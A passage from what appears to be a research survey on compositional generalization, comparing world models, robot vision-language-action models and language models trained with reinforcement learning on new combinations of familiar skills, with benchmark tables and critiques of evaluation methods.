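| TwoRoom: go through a gap between two rooms | TR-Route: follow a bent path | – |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into place | Avoid-T: go to a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: place the block the opposite way round; Antigoal: push it away from its usual goal |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target box | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it away |
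| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

The training data come from experts pursuing the base goal, which creates a shortcut. Suppose the expert always takes the action π(z) in state z, and T(z, a) is the true result of action a. The predictor

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

ignores the action it receives, yet it has zero error on the expert's data. It is useless for planning because it predicts the same outcome for every action. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) points out that the more precision a task demands, the less the demonstrations can vary. Models of such tasks therefore have the least reason to use the action.

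A test that pairs familiar states with familiar actions the expert never took there exposes this predictor, provided that different actions have different effects.

### Checking that each factor is familiar

Suppose a state has K factors, such as the positions of the agent and the block. Let Z₁, …, Z_K be the sets of values they took in training and A the set of actions. The combinatorial space is then the product of these marginal supports:

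C× = Z₁ × … × Z_K × A

AnyGoal's tests must stay within C× but include combinations from the combinatorial gap, the part of C× missing from training. A value counts as familiar if it occurred at any moment in any training trajectory.

On the block-moving grid, a computer can count states exactly. AnyGoal's states are mostly continuous, so Nam and colleagues apply three statistical checks to each factor or small group of factors:

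- The range check requires each number to lie between its lowest and highest training values.
- The Mahalanobis check measures the distance from the training average, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the numbers: d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix. At least 95% of test points must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training distances.
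- The density check places a smooth bump on the training points and adds up the bumps. At least 95% of test points must have a higher density than the lowest 1% of training points.

The checks detect different problems. If all training positions lie near the diagonal of a square, an empty corner passes the range check but is far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance. If the training positions form a ring, its empty centre passes both the range and Mahalanobis checks, and only the density check shows that the agent has never been there.

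Every factor passed, but the checks allow some unfamiliar values. In TR-Route, for example, 95.7% of actions passed the density check, just above the threshold. According to the main text, all test points must pass the range check, but the appendix gives the requirement as only 99%.

The choice of factors also affects what counts as familiar, because familiar values can combine to create an unfamiliar physical situation, as with friction and gravity. In Insert-Peg, the checks cover each of the arm's five motor commands separately, so a test action may combine them in a new way and still count as familiar. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper's angle and the cube's orientation are each familiar, but together they produce a kind of grip that never occurred in training.

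### Estimating whether the combination is new

To measure novelty, Nam and colleagues join the action and the state into one list of numbers and estimate its density. They report the share of test points whose density exceeds that of the lowest 1% of training points. A low share means that most of the combinations were rare in training, though not necessarily absent. The list has 4 numbers in TwoRoom, 7 in Push-T, 18 in Cube and 33 in Insert-Peg.

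Density estimates become unreliable as the list grows. *Outlier detection for mixed-type data* (2023) cites a calculation that matching the accuracy possible with 50 observations of one number takes more than a million observations of ten numbers. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) shows that when the bumps are narrow, a few nearby training points can determine almost the entire estimate. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), wide bumps can reduce a density-based novelty score to little more than the distance from the average, so a new combination near the centre of the data may look familiar.

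AnyGoal's threshold adds another difficulty because it comes from the density at the training points, where each point's own bump raises the density. For a million samples of independent, normally distributed numbers, with the rule for bump width that Nam and colleagues use, a typical point's own bump contributes less than 1% of its density when each sample has 4 numbers, but nearly all of it when each has 33. A fresh sample from the same 33-number distribution has no bump of its own, so it would almost always fall below the threshold and look new.

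Physical constraints confine a real robot to a small part of the 33-dimensional space, which should reduce the problem. But a low share for an Insert-Peg variant is still hard to interpret without the share for fresh episodes of the base task to compare it with.

In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check on OGBench's cube task. They measure the distance from each test state to the nearest training state in a different episode, so that no state is compared with itself. The distance uses only the five numbers that give the positions of the cube and the gripper, so it ignores all other differences between states.

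### Planning from true states

All the models in AnyGoal plan in the same way. The program draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draws new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting plan, and it can plan once more if it misses the goal. In both base tasks and variants, the goal is always a state that a recorded trajectory reached 25 steps after the starting state, so a longer time horizon cannot explain a drop in success.

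Nam and colleagues tested three kinds of oracle-state predictor. Two are Transformers that differ in how the action enters the network, and the third is a generative model. Each cell shows success on the base task, then on the variant.

| Variant | Object contact | Transformer, action adjusts the layers | Transformer, action joined to the input | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | no | 100% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
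| Avoid-T | no | 93% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 89% → 99% |
| Avoid-Peg | no | 74% → 92% | 71% → 89% | 71% → 81% |
| Cube-Hop | no | 30% → 95% | 21% → 58% | 25% → 79% |
| Stack-T | yes | 93% → 71% | 92% → 67% | 89% → 54% |
| Antigoal | yes | 93% → 81% | 92% → 81% | 89% → 76% |
| Extract-Peg | yes | 74% → 17% | 71% → 25% | 71% → 19% |
| Cube-Diagonal | yes | 30% → 19% | 21% → 11% | 25% → 19% |

Every predictor got worse on all variants with object contact and on none without it. Since these predictors receive the true state, the drops cannot come from misreading images.

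However, some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Success in Cube-Hop requires the cube to be within 4 cm of its goal position, which is easy when the cube never has to move. The contact variants may also be harder than their base tasks. Training a predictor on the variants would show how much success is possible, but Nam and colleagues use them only for testing.

They also measure how accurately each model predicts recorded trajectories, and they mostly report the error relative to the base task. These ratios can mislead when the models' base errors differ widely. In Cube-Diagonal, the error of the first Transformer in the table grew 940-fold, from 0.000056 on the base task to about 0.053 on the variant. The generative predictor's error fell to 0.58 times its base value, from 0.052 to about 0.030. The Transformer's ratio is much larger mainly because it was far more accurate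 on the base task.

### Planning from images

The five image models differ in how they represent images. LeWM, SMWM and DINO-WM predict a code for the next image. LeWM and SMWM learn their codes from the training data, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder trained beforehand on a large collection of images. DriftWorld predicts pixels directly, and IRASim generates compressed video and decodes it into images.

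| Variant | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 89% → 81% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 73% | 76% → 62% |
| Avoid-T | 85% → 27% | 85% → 85% | 74% → 11% | 43% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Avoid-Peg | 27% → 28% | 70% → 74% | 35% → 37% | 63% → 69% | 2% → 35% |
| Cube-Hop | 31% → 7% | 73% → 75% | 60% → 89% | 31% → 49% | 11% → 6% |
| Stack-T | 85% → 46% | 85% → 32% | 74% → 41% | 43% → 19% | 5% → 4% |
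| Antigoal | 85% → 57% | 85% → 51% | 74% → 42% | 43% → 14% | 5% → 5% |
| Extract-Peg | 27% → 6% | 70% → 24% | 35% → 11% | 63% → 19% | 2% → 9% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 31% → 27% | 73% → 52% | 60% → 55% | 31% → 35% | 11% → 7% |

Avoid-T gives the clearest sign of trouble with images. LeWM fell from 85% to 27% there, while an oracle-state predictor with the same architecture rose from 93% to 100%. One possible reason is that a new combination of familiar factors can produce an unfamiliar image. An encoder that has seen the agent in every position and the block in every position may still misread an image that shows both in a new arrangement.

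SMWM stayed at 85% in Avoid-T, so it is possible to read the pictures. SMWM has the same type of encoder and predictor as LeWM, but its training also requires another network to recover the action from two successive codes. This may have preserved information that LeWM's codes lost, although SMWM also predicts from one past image instead of three. DINO-WM's fall to 11% shows that a general-purpose encoder does not guarantee success.

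In Extract-Peg, the oracle-state predictors also fail, so at least some of the errors come from the dynamics. It is unclear from this comparison whether perception causes more. Outside TwoRoom, IRASim's base scores are too low for changes in them to mean much.

A model working from images can also outscore one given the oracle state, so the oracle-state score is not an upper limit and the remaining gap cannot be attributed to vision. On the base Cube task, SMWM reached 73% from images, while the best oracle-state predictor reached 30%. Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned code can arrange states in a way that suits the planner better. With the oracle state, the planner minimises the distance to the goal over all 15 numbers, including the gripper's velocity and the cube's orientation, which do not count towards success.

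### Better predictions and worse plans

TwoRoom avoids the problem of unfamiliar images because only the agent's position changes, and the test positions are familiar. Over 25 steps, all five image models predicted TR-Route more accurately than the base task, with errors between 0.01 and 0.94 times their base values. Yet LeWM, DriftWorld and IRASim planned worse on TR-Route than on the base task, while SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%.

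Nam and colleagues attribute this to the space in which the models measure distance. A planner needs predicted outcomes that are closer to the goal to also be closer in that space. If a model encodes two distant positions similarly, even a perfect prediction can lead to a bad plan. DriftWorld and IRASim compare pixels, which may give the planner little guidance when the agent is small and does not overlap the agent in the goal image.

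Qiu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OGBench's cube task. LeWM had the lowest prediction error of five models but succeeded in only 3.7% of their harder tests. Their own model, AD-WM, had the highest error and succeeded in 52%. (Each model's error uses its own codes, so the errors are only roughly comparable.)

A model can have a small prediction error and still be useless for planning. Most of an image stays the same from one moment to the next, so a predictor that outputs the current code unchanged makes only a small error, but it gives every plan the same score. AD-WM instead predicts the change in the code, and its training encourages predictions from which another network can recover the action. On its own, predicting the change raised success from 3.7% to 34.7%.

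The harder tests start with the gripper away from the cube, and some also move the cube by up to 4 cm. With the largest shift, 72% of starting states were unusually far from any training state, even though the cube's position was still within the range seen in training.

| Starting states | LeWM | AD-WM |
|---|---|---|
| original test | 73% | 91% |
| gripper away from the cube | 8% | 74% |
| cube also moved by up to 4 cm | 0% | 25% |

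Most of LeWM's drop comes before the researchers move the cube at all, so new combinations of positions explain little of it. They explain more of AD-WM's drop, most of which occurs as the shift grows.

### Measuring whether a model uses the action

A more direct way to look for the expert shortcut is to change the action and see whether the prediction changes. Nam and colleagues hold the state s fixed, replace the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′ and average the change in the model's internal representation φ:

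S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

In the simpler environments, the alternatives form a three-by-three grid of movements. Insert-Peg's motor commands do not correspond to simple directions, so the researchers chose actions that moved the hand to nine well-spaced points.

LeWM was less sensitive to actions in states where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. In Push-T, for example, the expert almost always moves towards the block when far from it, and the model responds less to other actions there. This matches the failure in Avoid-T, where the agent has to move elsewhere.

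Low sensitivity does not prove that the prediction is wrong. When the agent is pressed against a wall, for example, several actions have the same result. To settle such cases, one could run the same nine actions in the simulator and measure how much their true outcomes differ. If the model's predictions differ much less than the true outcomes, the model is failing to capture differences between the actions that affect the result.

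Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, test whether a model ignores actions by comparing its predictions with the true outcomes. During evaluation, they shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and divide the new prediction error by the original one. A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts almost as well with the wrong actions as with the right ones. They count actions as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1.

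They also locate failures by checking the parts of a model separately. If an image comes out wrong after being encoded and decoded without any prediction, the fault is in perception. In ten environments that the original training did not include, they retrained different parts of the model on data from random actions. The last column compares the predicted images with simply repeating the last image, and a negative number means that the model did worse than repetition.

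| Parts retrained | Action-shuffle ratio | Gain in image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.29 | −12.5 decibels |
| dynamics | 1.73 | −11.3 decibels |
| encoder, decoder and dynamics | 2.00 | +2.7 decibels |

Retraining the dynamics made the model respond more to actions but barely improved the images, because the decoder could not draw the new environments. Someone looking only at image accuracy might have concluded that the dynamics had learned nothing. These environments contain unfamiliar visual elements, so the experiment shows how to locate a failure but does not test how well the model recombines familiar elements.

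### When recombination is possible

Nam and colleagues describe one case in which a model can handle new combinations reliably. It requires that the next value of each factor depend on only a few of the current factors and actions:

next z_k = T_k,r(u_k)

Here u_k contains the inputs that affect factor k, and r is the type of interaction, such as free motion, contact or grasping. If each u_k in the test is familiar for its type of interaction, the model never has to apply its rules to unfamiliar inputs, even when the full state is new.

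If the model has learned the right rules, and its rule for factor k has an error of at most ε_k on familiar inputs, then its total error on the new combination is at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

With four factors and a maximum error of 0.01 each, the total is at most 0.02.

This argument fits the oracle-state results. In Avoid-T, while the agent moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and action, but not on the block. The agent has probably moved in most directions from most positions in training, because the block was in different places. In Cube-Diagonal, the cube's motion depends on how the gripper holds it, and the diagonal grip is new, so familiar gripper and cube angles are not enough.

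The weak assumption is that the model has learned the right rules. If the agent always moves towards the block in training, the block's position predicts the agent's movement just as well as the action does. A model may then learn to predict movement from the block's position instead of the action, even though the data cover all the inputs that matter.

Before AnyGoal, *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) used this idea to create training data. If two objects do not affect each other in either of two recorded transitions, a program can combine the motion of one object from the first recording with the motion of the other from the second to get a valid new transition.

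Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, replaced this swapping with a learned model, which also works when the factors share some inputs. They proved that knowing which inputs matter can exponentially reduce the data needed. For instance, if two objects can each be in 100 positions, there are 10,000 joint positions, but a model that treats the objects separately only has to learn 100 positions for each.

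The same argument does not carry over easily to policies and value functions. Pitis and colleagues give the example of pool balls. While the balls are far apart, the next position of each depends only on that ball, but the best shot depends on all of them because they may collide later. They therefore use the model to generate new transitions, so that the policy can be trained on the new combinations before it encounters them.

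Hansen and Wang regard all the failures they study as gaps in data coverage, so they propose a more general remedy. Drawing training examples equally from every task, instead of in proportion to its number of images, raised the action-shuffle ratio by 0.29 on average across 200 tasks. Nam and colleagues consider it unrealistic to cover every combination of states and actions. But if the factors depend on few inputs, the data only need to cover the combinations of those inputs, which makes collecting enough data more feasible.

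### Varying actions and perception separately

*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) separates action from perception through its choice of tasks. A simulated robot arm learns a sequence of simple tasks, then a final task that combines them. It can practise only the current task, so it may forget earlier ones.

| What the final task combines | Earlier tasks | Final task |
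|---|---|---|
| Actions | reach within each of three planes | reach anywhere in space |
| Actions | pick up a cube; place a cube | pick up and place a cube |
| Perception | move a cube from red to blue bin, yellow to blue, red to purple | yellow to purple |
| Perception | move a red block; move a blue block | stack the two blocks |
| Both | move a cube; open a drawer | open the drawer and put the cube inside |
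| Both | move a cube; close a box | put the cube in the box and close it |

The bin tasks form a factorial split, with two starting bins, two destination bins and one combination left until last. The block tasks make it harder to tell perception failures from dynamics failures, because stacking involves contact between two blocks as well as a new image.

Unlike AnyGoal, this benchmark lets the agent practise the final task. Forward transfer measures how much faster the agent learns this task than an agent that starts from scratch. Zero means no benefit, and a negative score means earlier training slowed the agent down. Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks, measured on a scale where 100 is a scripted expert's performance. Zhou and colleagues tested two established world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and averaged each model's results over four training methods.

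| What the final task combines | DreamerV3: forgetting | DreamerV3: transfer | TD-MPC2: forgetting | TD-MPC2: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6 | 22 | 32 | 17 |
| Perception | 12 | 25 | 58 | −2 |
| Both | 30 | 16 | 69 | 2 |

For both models, forgetting was lowest when only actions changed and highest when actions and perception changed together. Transfer followed a different order. When perception changed, earlier tasks helped DreamerV3 learn slightly faster, whereas TD-MPC2 lost all benefit from them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3 retains more of the scene because it must reconstruct each image, while TD-MPC2 keeps only what helps with the current task. Each row averages only two sequences, and the tasks in the last row also have more stages, so the differences do not come from perception and action alone.

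The four training methods differed in how they protected earlier knowledge. Mixing in 5% of the old data gave the best transfer and caused roughly half as much forgetting as ordinary training. Penalising changes to important parameters reduced forgetting but left the models slower on the final task than models trained from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues also tested PWM, a modular relative of TD-MPC2. For each new task, PWM adds three small networks, called experts, that predict the dynamics. It freezes the old experts and learns how much weight to give each one. With an ordinary encoder, PWM did about as well as TD-MPC2. They then gave both models the same frozen encoder, pretrained on demonstrations of all the tasks. PWM's forgetting was 4, compared with 35 for TD-MPC2, while their transfer scores were similar at 36 and 38.

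Like oracle states, the fixed encoder prevents changes in perception from disturbing the dynamics. It had already been trained on images of the final tasks, so the result shows what modular dynamics can do once the perception problem is solved. PWM also gains parameters with every task, which may account for part of its advantage.

The researchers switched off some of PWM's experts during the final task to test whether it reused its earlier knowledge. In the bin sequence, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the full model, while the new ones alone did poorly. The old experts also remained useful in the drawer sequence. But PWM assigns one fixed set of weights to a whole task, so it cannot use one group of experts to open the drawer and another to move the cube.

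## Pretrained robot and language models

Most of the agents described so far learned from data that the researchers chose and could search. Developers train a pretrained model on a huge collection of text, images or robot recordings, and researchers then adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Researchers can withhold a combination from the fine-tuning data. However, they usually cannot show that the pretraining data lacked it, because such collections are enormous and often unpublished, so part of the joint support is unknown.

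Possible exposure during pretraining casts more doubt on a model's successes than on its failures. If a model puts a green cube on a yellow plate without any demonstration of that task in fine-tuning, it may have combined two skills, or it may have seen something very similar in pretraining. If it fails, extra exposure cannot be the reason. Robot researchers mostly accept this uncertainty and control only the fine-tuning data. Some language researchers instead invent elements that the pretraining data cannot have contained.

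### Two robot skills in a row

A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of robot movements. It usually builds on a network pretrained on images and text. These models mostly learn by imitation, as in behavioural cloning, with no reward for finishing a task. Their results are therefore evidence about imitation with pretraining and do not show what reinforcement learning would achieve.

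*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the RoboCombine benchmark. Models train on simulated demonstrations of 50 single skills, such as placing a mouse on a pad or turning a switch. The test uses 19 ordered pairs of these skills that never appear in sequence in the demonstrations. Each policy attempts every pair 20 times, for a total of 380 episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes both skills in the right order.

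A robot can fail such a test because it misreads the long instruction or moves on to the second skill at the wrong moment. To rule out these causes, the researchers also ran a version in which the program gives one instruction at a time and switches at the correct moment. The second column of the table shows the square of the single-skill success rate, an estimate of how often both skills would succeed if they did not affect each other.

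| Model | Single skills | Both, if independent | Pairs, one instruction at a time | Pairs, one long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 79% | 19.7% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 84% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 75% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 68% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The estimates are rough because the single-skill rates come from earlier papers and average over all 50 skills, but the shortfall is far too large for that to explain. Success also depends on which skills are paired. Motus turns a switch 84% of the time when that is the only task. It completed 35% of episodes that required putting bread in a basket and then turning the switch, but none that required placing a container, a fan or a phone first.

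Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a "start state gap". In the demonstrations, every skill begins with the arm in its usual position. In a pair, the second skill begins wherever the first one ended, perhaps with the arm stretched across the table and an object in a new place. The arm position is familiar from the end of the first skill and the instruction from the second, but the model was never trained on the two together. As in the open tests on the block-moving grid, the route to the goal passes through unfamiliar states.

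They tested this explanation by making three changes to a policy based on π0.5, again giving it one instruction at a time. The first column follows from the other two.

| Change | First skill completed | Second completed after the first | Both in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35% | 8% | 3% |
| extra training from randomly disturbed starts | 34% | 13% | 4% |
| arm returned to its starting position between skills | 32% | 30% | 9% |
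| extra training from states late in other demonstrations | 46% | 40% | 18% |

Moving the arm back raised success on the second skill from 8% to 30% without extra training, so the arm's position accounts for much of the problem. The last method, PRTI, trains each skill from states near the end of successful single-skill demonstrations. It uses no demonstrations of complete skill pairs, but it shows the model examples of one skill starting roughly where another ends. Temporal data augmentation similarly provided examples of missing state-goal pairs in mazes.

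The first column shows that the unmodified policy failed at the first skill in about two thirds of the episodes. A gap in start states between skills cannot explain these failures, since no skill came before the first. The policy may have failed because the objects for both tasks were on the table, so even the first image differed from those in the demonstrations.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of some complete sequences. It succeeded on 40.0% of the sequences it had trained on, 15.0% of new sequences that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% of sequences with no overlap. A similar experiment on a real robot measured average progress through sequences of two to five steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on complete sequences, π0.5 scored 0.57 on the familiar ones and 0.05 on those with no overlap. When it had trained only on single skills and received one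 instruction at a time, it scored 0.52 on the first set and 0.77 on the second. This suggests that the sequences with no overlap were not harder in themselves, although each set had only four sequences, with five attempts at each.

### Cubes and plates of the same colour

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a factorial split. A simulated robot arm picks up one of four coloured cubes and puts it on one of four coloured plates, which makes 16 combinations. The fine-tuning data contain 50 demonstrations of each of the four same-colour combinations, and the other twelve are for testing. Every cube and plate is familiar, but the demonstrations never show that the two colours can differ.

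The table gives success on the demonstrated combinations, then on the withheld ones, for three pretrained models.

| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 100% → 8% | 100% → 3% | 99% → 1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 100% → 46% | 98% → 1% | 98% → 3% |
| Fine-tuning with the vision-language part frozen | 99% → 21% | 48% → 3% | 92% → 2% |
| CAG-VA | 96% → 67% | 51% → 7% | 89% → 5% |
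| Skill Composition | 100% → 26% | 100% → 13% | 100% → 13% |
| CRAFT | 99% → 84% | 94% → 64% | 99% → 72% |

LoRA adapts the vision-language part by training a small number of added parameters. CAG-VA compares the movements predicted with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. Skill Composition trains on picking and placing separately, then performs them in sequence. CRAFT is the new method.

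Yang and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a shortcut. The images often reveal which task a demonstration shows, so a model can reproduce the movements without relying much on the instruction. They found a similar pattern in models that others had fine-tuned on LIBERO, an established set of simulated robot tasks. Four such models averaged 89% to 97% success on six demonstrated pick-and-place tasks, but 2% to 51% on five new combinations of the same objects and destinations. When told to put a wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack, as in one of its demonstrations. In 38% of its attempts at the new combinations, it completed a demonstrated task with the right object and the wrong destination. The robot could evidently grasp and carry the object, so poor control did not cause those failures.

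CRAFT changes the training examples. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot reaching for the blue cube, with the instruction to put it on the blue plate:

1. The program keeps the image but changes the instruction, for example to "pick the red cube and place it on the green plate". No demonstration shows the right movement for this image and instruction.
2. The network produces two codes. The skill code depends on the image and the instruction and should represent "pick the red cube". The state code depends only on the image.
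3. The program finds a demonstration in which the robot does pick up the red cube. It combines the new skill code with the state code from that demonstration.
4. Training adjusts the skill code until the network predicts the movement recorded in that demonstration.

If the new instruction changes only a later step, such as the one involving the plate, the current movement should stay the same, so the program uses the original demonstration as the target. A further training objective makes skill codes interchangeable between different executions of the same skill. All three parts matter, since the same π0.5 network scored 2% on the withheld combinations with the ordinary objective alone and at most 15% with any partial version tested.

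CRAFT's training therefore includes the withheld instructions but no demonstrations of them. The random goals on the block-moving grid similarly added new pairs to training without adding a route. CRAFT also relies on skill labels for each part of a demonstration and assumes that the steps always come in the same order.

In a harder version, the robot also had to press a button. The demonstrations covered two of the eight combinations. On the other six, CRAFT scored 63%, 41% and 32% with the three models, while no other method exceeded 22%. On a real robot with four cubes and four plates, π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at demonstrated combinations and 9 of 60 at withheld ones. With CRAFT, it succeeded in 19 of 20 and 43 of 60.

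In the simulated test, each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its colour, so the withheld combinations require longer movements than any demonstration shows. Part of the drop may come from these movements, although CRAFT's results show that the arm can make them. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the withheld combinations. They did this for every method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores are probably somewhat higher than a fresh test would give.

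Not knowing what was in the pretraining data matters most for π0.5. It scored 51% on the new LIBERO combinations, while the earlier π0 scored 3%. It also did much better on the withheld cubes and plates when fine-tuning changed its vision-language part less. The test cannot show whether π0.5 recombined the demonstrated skills or retained a general ability, learned in pretraining, to follow such instructions.

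### Reinforcement learning on older language tests

Several studies of language models compare imitation directly with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses four established tests. In SCAN, the model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS, it translates sentences into logical formulas, and in GeoQuery and CFQ, it translates questions into database queries.

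The supervised models learn to reproduce the correct output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The other models get some supervised training first, then train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each input, the model produces eight answers and a program scores each complete answer. Training makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely.

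One version gives a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The composite version gives partial credit:

R = 0.1 × (share of the correct parts present) + 0.2 × (share of positions with the correct structure)

For the command above, the answer JUMP LTURN LTURN contains both correct parts. Its structure, x₁x₂x₂, matches the correct structure, x₁x₁x₂, in two of three positions. The reward is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.23, compared with 0.3 for a correct answer.

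The table gives the share of exactly correct answers after supervised training, then with the simple reward, then with the composite reward.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 12%, 18%, 23% | 18%, 23%, 22% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69%, 72%, 71% | 78%, 79%, 79% |
| COGS | 81%, 84%, 83% | 82%, 83%, 83% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50%, 52%, 52% | 74%, 75%, 78% |
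| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43%, 46%, 46% | 28%, 32%, 34% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81%, 83%, 84% | 79%, 81%, 81% |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but mostly by a few points. Fu and Liu note that the gains were generally larger on longer outputs, which test productivity, than on new combinations. The simple reward worked about as well as the composite one.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared when the models had ten attempts. On the longer SCAN outputs, supervised Llama got 11% right in one attempt and 24% right in at least one of ten. Llama trained with the composite reward got 24% right in both cases. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The supervised models' wrong answers also contained more word sequences common in the training data, which suggests that these models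 relied on familiar patterns.

All four tests are older than the models and publicly available, so pretraining may have included some of the test examples. Any overlap would affect both the supervised and reinforcement-learning versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either version's scores.

### Functions with invented names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the contamination problem by writing 25 functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas".

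In the first stage, Llama 3.1 learns each function separately. It is given the definition and a string, and it writes out its reasoning and the result. The researchers keep the correct answers, delete the definition from the prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains, so the model has to recall what func_16 does. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

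In the second stage, the model practises problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) without seeing the functions' definitions. The researchers divide the functions into two groups, train the model on combinations from one group and test it on combinations from the other. Each function in the test is familiar from the first stage, but the model has never practised combining it with anything.

The invented names acquired their meanings only in the first stage, so no document in the pretraining data contains the answer to a test problem. The researchers therefore know which combinations of these names the model has practised, even though they cannot inspect that data.

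| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | below 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The results for two functions are the clearest evidence about recombination, because the test problems are no longer than those in training. The results for three functions also depend on how well the model handles longer problems. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse these two abilities. They separate them by grouping solutions to an arithmetic puzzle according to the structure of the calculation.

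Unlike Fu and Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept its advantage on hard problems even with extra attempts. On problems with five functions, its lead over the first-stage model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. The results may differ because Fu and Liu began reinforcement learning with models that had already received supervised training on combinations, while Yuan's model had practised only single functions.

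The types of error also changed after reinforcement learning on pairs of functions. On problems with three functions, more than half of the first-stage model's answers had ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. This error disappeared after the training, and most remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had never learned basic Countdown failed completely.

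Only the function names are new, however. The operations include reversing a string, removing vowels and sorting letters. Nested function calls are common in computer code, so the model may have learned to follow them during pretraining. It may then have learned to stop after one function in the first stage, which contains only single functions, and reinforcement learning may have restored the earlier behavior. Testing the original model on nested calls, with the definitions provided, would show how well it could combine functions before either stage.

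Some functions are also duplicates. Two repeat a string a given number of times, and two others rotate it. If the random division puts one copy in each group, the model practises combining an operation that should be new in the test. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) removes such duplicates, leaving 21 functions. It also keeps all orderings of the same functions together, in either the training problems or the test problems.

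### When rewards can teach combination

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study, reached a more negative conclusion. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on single mathematical skills, but the improvement rarely carried over to problems that required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that such training never rewards combining skills. Their own model also failed to combine functions when it practised them only one at a time.

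The results in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) are harder to reconcile with Yuan's. The paper uses arithmetic problems in which 11 arbitrary symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10, with a new assignment in every problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen first learned to solve single problems from supervised data, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on these chains if the supervised data also included chains of two, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though it rewarded combining problems.

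A likely explanation is that the model must sometimes succeed before rewards can help. If all its attempts at a problem are wrong, they receive the same reward, so GRPO does not update the model toward any of them. Yuan's model could already solve some pairs after many attempts, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three and used a much smaller model.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this condition mathematically. Let p be the chance that the model takes a useful step, and let Δ be how much more often an attempt succeeds with the step than without it. Among the rewarded attempts, the step is more common than before by an amount proportional to

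p(1 − p)Δ

Reinforcement learning gives a model no training signal for a step it never takes. In experiments based on Yuan's functions, Kong and colleagues got the best results when supervised examples covered all the functions and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations missing from those examples. A test of new combinations on such a model has to use ones withheld from both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

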